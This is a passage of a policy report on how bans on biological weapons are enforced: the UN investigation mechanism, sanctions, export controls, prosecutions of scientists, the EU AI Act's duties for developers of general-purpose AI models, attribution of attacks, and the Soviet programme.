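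Governments nominate the investigators, and the UN calls on them when needed rather than employing them permanently. In July 2026 the list had 649 experts available for missions, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). UNODA's three training courses from May to July had only 42 participants in total. That is slow progress for such a large group, although many of the experts already do similar work in their own countries.

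The larger problem for a ban on AI-made weapons is that the mandate covers only the use of weapons. If a military laboratory designed a virus with AI and stored it in a freezer, the Secretary-General could not send a team under this mechanism. An accuser would have to rely on Articles V and VI instead.

### Sanctions and export controls

Governments can impose their own penalties when they cannot get a decision from the Security Council. A 1991 US law requires sanctions on a country that the president determines has used chemical or biological weapons. The United States applied it to Russia after the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. In 2020 the United States also restricted exports to several Russian military institutes that it linked to chemical and biological weapons programmes.

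Despite these measures, Russia and North Korea still run secret offensive programmes, according to an American government assessment cited in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment. Sanctions may have made these programmes slower or more expensive, but outsiders cannot measure that.

Governments use export controls to keep materials from a suspected weapons programme before it produces anything. In the 1980s Iraq lawfully bought anthrax bacteria from an American culture collection, and it later used bacteria from abroad in its weapons programme. In 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with imported ingredients, Australia called the first meeting of what became the Australia Group. The group later added biological agents and equipment to its lists of controlled goods.

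When one member refuses an export licence because it fears the item could be used for weapons, it tells the others, and they agree not to approve essentially the same sale without first consulting the member that refused. A company therefore can't easily get around a refusal by shipping from another member country. An exporter who ignores the rules can be prosecuted under national law, but a government that applies them loosely faces only complaints from the other members. China and Russia do not belong to the group.

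Export controls are hard to apply to AI models. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted open weights, because export controls generally do not cover information that anyone can obtain. In May, days before companies had to comply, the government announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Controls on chips and laboratory equipment are easier to enforce, because customs officers can stop a shipment.

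### Laboratories and scientists

A scientist who makes a biological weapon should face prosecution at home, because Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit and prevent such work. In the United States and Britain the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. But what counts as a crime varies between countries, so the same work may not be prosecutable everywhere.

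In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post using the letterhead of a laboratory he had made up. Owning the bacteria was not illegal at the time, so prosecutors charged him with fraud, and he received probation. In 1996, Congress tightened the rules on transferring dangerous germs.

Many such gaps remain. VERTIC (2021), a London non-profit that helps governments write these laws, lists 137 measures relevant to implementing the BWC. According to CBW Events, some governments have not found parliamentary time for a law, and others lack the money to enforce the one they have. UNIDIR's *Soft Launch of the Biological Weapons Convention National Implementation Measures Database* introduces a public, searchable collection of parties' national measures, which governments and researchers can check for gaps. The database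 can show that a country has a criminal law, but the law's existence alone is poor evidence that police and prosecutors are ready to use it.

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have to tell an international organisation what laws they have passed to implement it. According to the OPCW (2025), only 166 of the 193 parties had reported passing one, and the other 27 had either passed none or not sent in the information. Only 130 had laws covering all the basic requirements. The BWC has no comparable organisation to press governments for an answer, so its parties' record on passing such laws is unlikely to be better.

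Courts have convicted scientists of breaking ordinary rules more often than of making weapons. In 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher in Texas, reported that vials of the bacteria were missing from his laboratory. A jury acquitted him of lying to federal agents about the vials but convicted him of financial offences and of shipping plague samples to Tanzania without the right permit, and he received a two-year sentence. In China, He Jiankui, who forged the ethics approval for his work on gene-edited babies, received a three-year sentence for practising medicine illegally. These charges are easier to prove than hostile intent, but they can also make a careless scientist look like a terrorist.

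A scientist who works for the state may go unpunished. South Africa joined the BWC in 1975 but ran a secret chemical and biological weapons programme in the 1980s and early 1990s. Wouter Basson, the doctor in charge, went on trial after the end of white minority rule, and a court acquitted him in 2002.

Funders can act on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs. In 2023 the US health department barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from its funding for ten years, after the institute failed to hand over records about its coronavirus research. In January 2025 the department barred the American non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, which had passed federal money to the institute, for five years. Neither decision depended on proof that the research had caused an outbreak. The penalty was much more serious for EcoHealth, which relied on American grants, than for the Wuhan institute, which is run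 by the Chinese state and has other sources of money.

Journals can retract a paper, which harms the author's reputation but does little for security, because readers have already copied any dangerous information and the retraction may draw attention to it. Editors usually retract papers for errors, fraud or ethical violations, and a correct result that somebody might misuse does not fit those grounds well. Editors therefore need to identify the danger before publication.

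### AI companies

The European Union has the strongest penalties for developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose what it calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, an amount only the largest developers reach. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

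Biological risk falls within these duties. The Act's preamble refers to models that could make biological weapons easier to develop, and the EU's voluntary code for developers requires signatories always to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among other risks. A company could therefore break the law by releasing a highly capable model without properly examining its biological abilities, even if nobody misused it.

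The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

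The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers. That is weak evidence about how strict it will be, because it has held the powers for only four months and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For a company hoping to sell to European customers, an order to withdraw a model might matter more than a fine.

The Act has gaps in its coverage of biology. A tool that only designs proteins is probably not a general-purpose model, and the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. It also excludes military uses, so it provides no penalty for a government laboratory that builds its own model for weapons work.

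Penalties are smaller in the United States, where California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the state's law on leading AI developers. Congress has passed no equivalent federal law, so a company's duties still depend partly on where it does business.

AI companies can also punish users by closing their accounts, as Anthropic did in the cases it described in September. A company can do this within minutes, without proving a crime. But the user may open another account, switch to a competitor or download an open-weight model, and the company can no longer see what they are doing. If the evidence suggests a real plan for an attack, it would be better to inform the police first and let them decide when to alert the suspect. For an honest biologist whose account a filter has closed by mistake, the most important safeguard is a quick appeal to a person who understands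 the research.

### People outside any institution

Someone working alone at home has no funder or employer who can penalise them, so enforcement depends mostly on criminal law. It works best when police act before an attack. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made the poison ricin and was planning an Islamist attack. In 2020 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison for offences that included making a biological weapon.

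Even finding out that an outbreak was a deliberate attack can take a long time. In 1984, members of the Rajneesh religious group made 751 people ill in Oregon by putting salmonella in salad bars. Health officials at first suspected unhygienic restaurant workers. They learned the truth about a year later, after the group's leader publicly accused some of his followers, and after investigators found matching bacteria in the group's laboratory. Two of the organisers went to prison.

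The threat of prison may not deter a person who expects to die or who welcomes mass death. For such people, checks on models and synthetic DNA matter more than the length of the prison term, although laws against preparation still let police intervene early.

### Proving who made an agent

Every penalty for an attack depends on attribution, which means showing who was responsible. Investigators have to establish that an outbreak was deliberate, identify the germ, trace it to a source, and connect the source to particular people. Biology helps most with identifying and tracing the germ. Comparing its genome with those of stored samples can narrow the search to a few laboratories, but it cannot show who took the germ from storage.

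Genetic evidence from the anthrax letters of 2001 led the FBI to a flask at a US Army laboratory, and after almost seven years it concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, had sent the letters. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence, though Patrick and Barton present his guilt as a fact. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the science alone could not establish with certainty where the anthrax had come from.

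An agent designed with AI might be harder to trace. If someone made it from synthetic DNA, laboratories might not have a close relative to compare it with. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that AI could design agents that escape existing attribution methods, but also expects AI to help investigators keep up. Software can look for patterns in how an engineered sequence was put together, since laboratories tend to reuse familiar parts. These patterns could suggest where to look, but an attacker could copy those of another laboratory.

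Showing that someone used AI is a separate task, and the germ itself will seldom prove it, because a strange sequence might come from a model, a skilled biologist or evolution. Better evidence would be a design file on a seized computer that matches the germ or, unless the attacker used an open-weight model, an AI company's record of the conversation that produced the design.

Investigators would not always need to show that someone used AI to design a biological weapon, since the Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapon however it was designed. The use of AI would matter mainly for deciding whether a developer had neglected its duties or whether someone had committed an AI-specific offence.

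Governments also have to persuade one another that a rule has been broken, often using secret intelligence. In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim relied heavily on one unreliable informant, and inspectors found no such laboratories after the invasion. A government making a similar accusation about AI would have to show much more of its evidence, even at some risk to its sources.

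Spiez Laboratory's *10th UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop 2025* (2025) notes that results from a UN investigation may be used as evidence in court years later. Laboratories therefore have to record who handled each sample from the day it arrived, even if a trial seems unlikely.

### The Soviet programme and the value of unenforced rules

The Soviet Union is a strong example for people who think that unenforced norms are worthless. Its government was one of three that kept the BWC's official documents, yet it expanded its biological weapons programme while the treaty was coming into force. Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines, did much of the work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

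In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed about 70 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions the following year, but nobody took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. Private talks between the two governments resolved very little.

Stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow privately, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed. In September 1992 the three countries agreed to visit one another's sites. They completed three rounds of visits before the arrangement broke down, and foreign inspectors never gained access to Russia's main military biological laboratories. Moscow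 faced no formal penalty for almost two decades of violations. Western governments instead helped pay former weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly so that other states would not hire them.

This record shows that signing the treaty does not stop a determined government that can keep a secret, but it is weaker evidence that the treaty had no effect. The Soviet Union had to hide the work behind a medicines organisation, deny the Sverdlovsk accident and forgo openly threatening to use the weapons. When the evidence came out, Yeltsin did not claim that Russia had a right to them. Russia also dropped its reservation to the Geneva Protocol, which had preserved its right to retaliate with biological weapons if attacked with them first.

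Most other states have also stayed away from these weapons. UNIDIR's 2019 study reports that about 25 states are believed to have had offensive programmes at some time in the past century, most of them small and short-lived. Jakob and colleagues list suspected programmes only in North Korea, Russia and possibly Syria, and describe Israel's position as uncertain. The norm is probably part of the reason, but so is the limited military usefulness of germs. When Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he gave their unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable effects as a reason.

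AI could weaken that second restraint. Patrick and Barton think AI may eventually help governments design more precise weapons, including ones aimed at particular groups or individuals. This is speculative, but if they are right, restraint would depend more on the norm and on penalties for breaking it. They want governments to impose such penalties, including through small groups of like-minded states.

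A shared rule makes this kind of joint action easier, because governments can debate the evidence without first debating whether the conduct is wrong. After the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States and Russia jointly pressed Syria into joining the Chemical Weapons Convention and giving up its declared stockpile. But the OPCW later found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again, and the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The BWC has no procedure for imposing even this mild punishment.

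Norms also affect the people a secret programme needs. Pasechnik took a great personal risk to reveal work his government had promised the world it would not do. An engineer asked to remove a model's biological safeguards for a military customer might have similar doubts, and would be more likely to speak up if the law clearly forbade the work and protected people who reported it.
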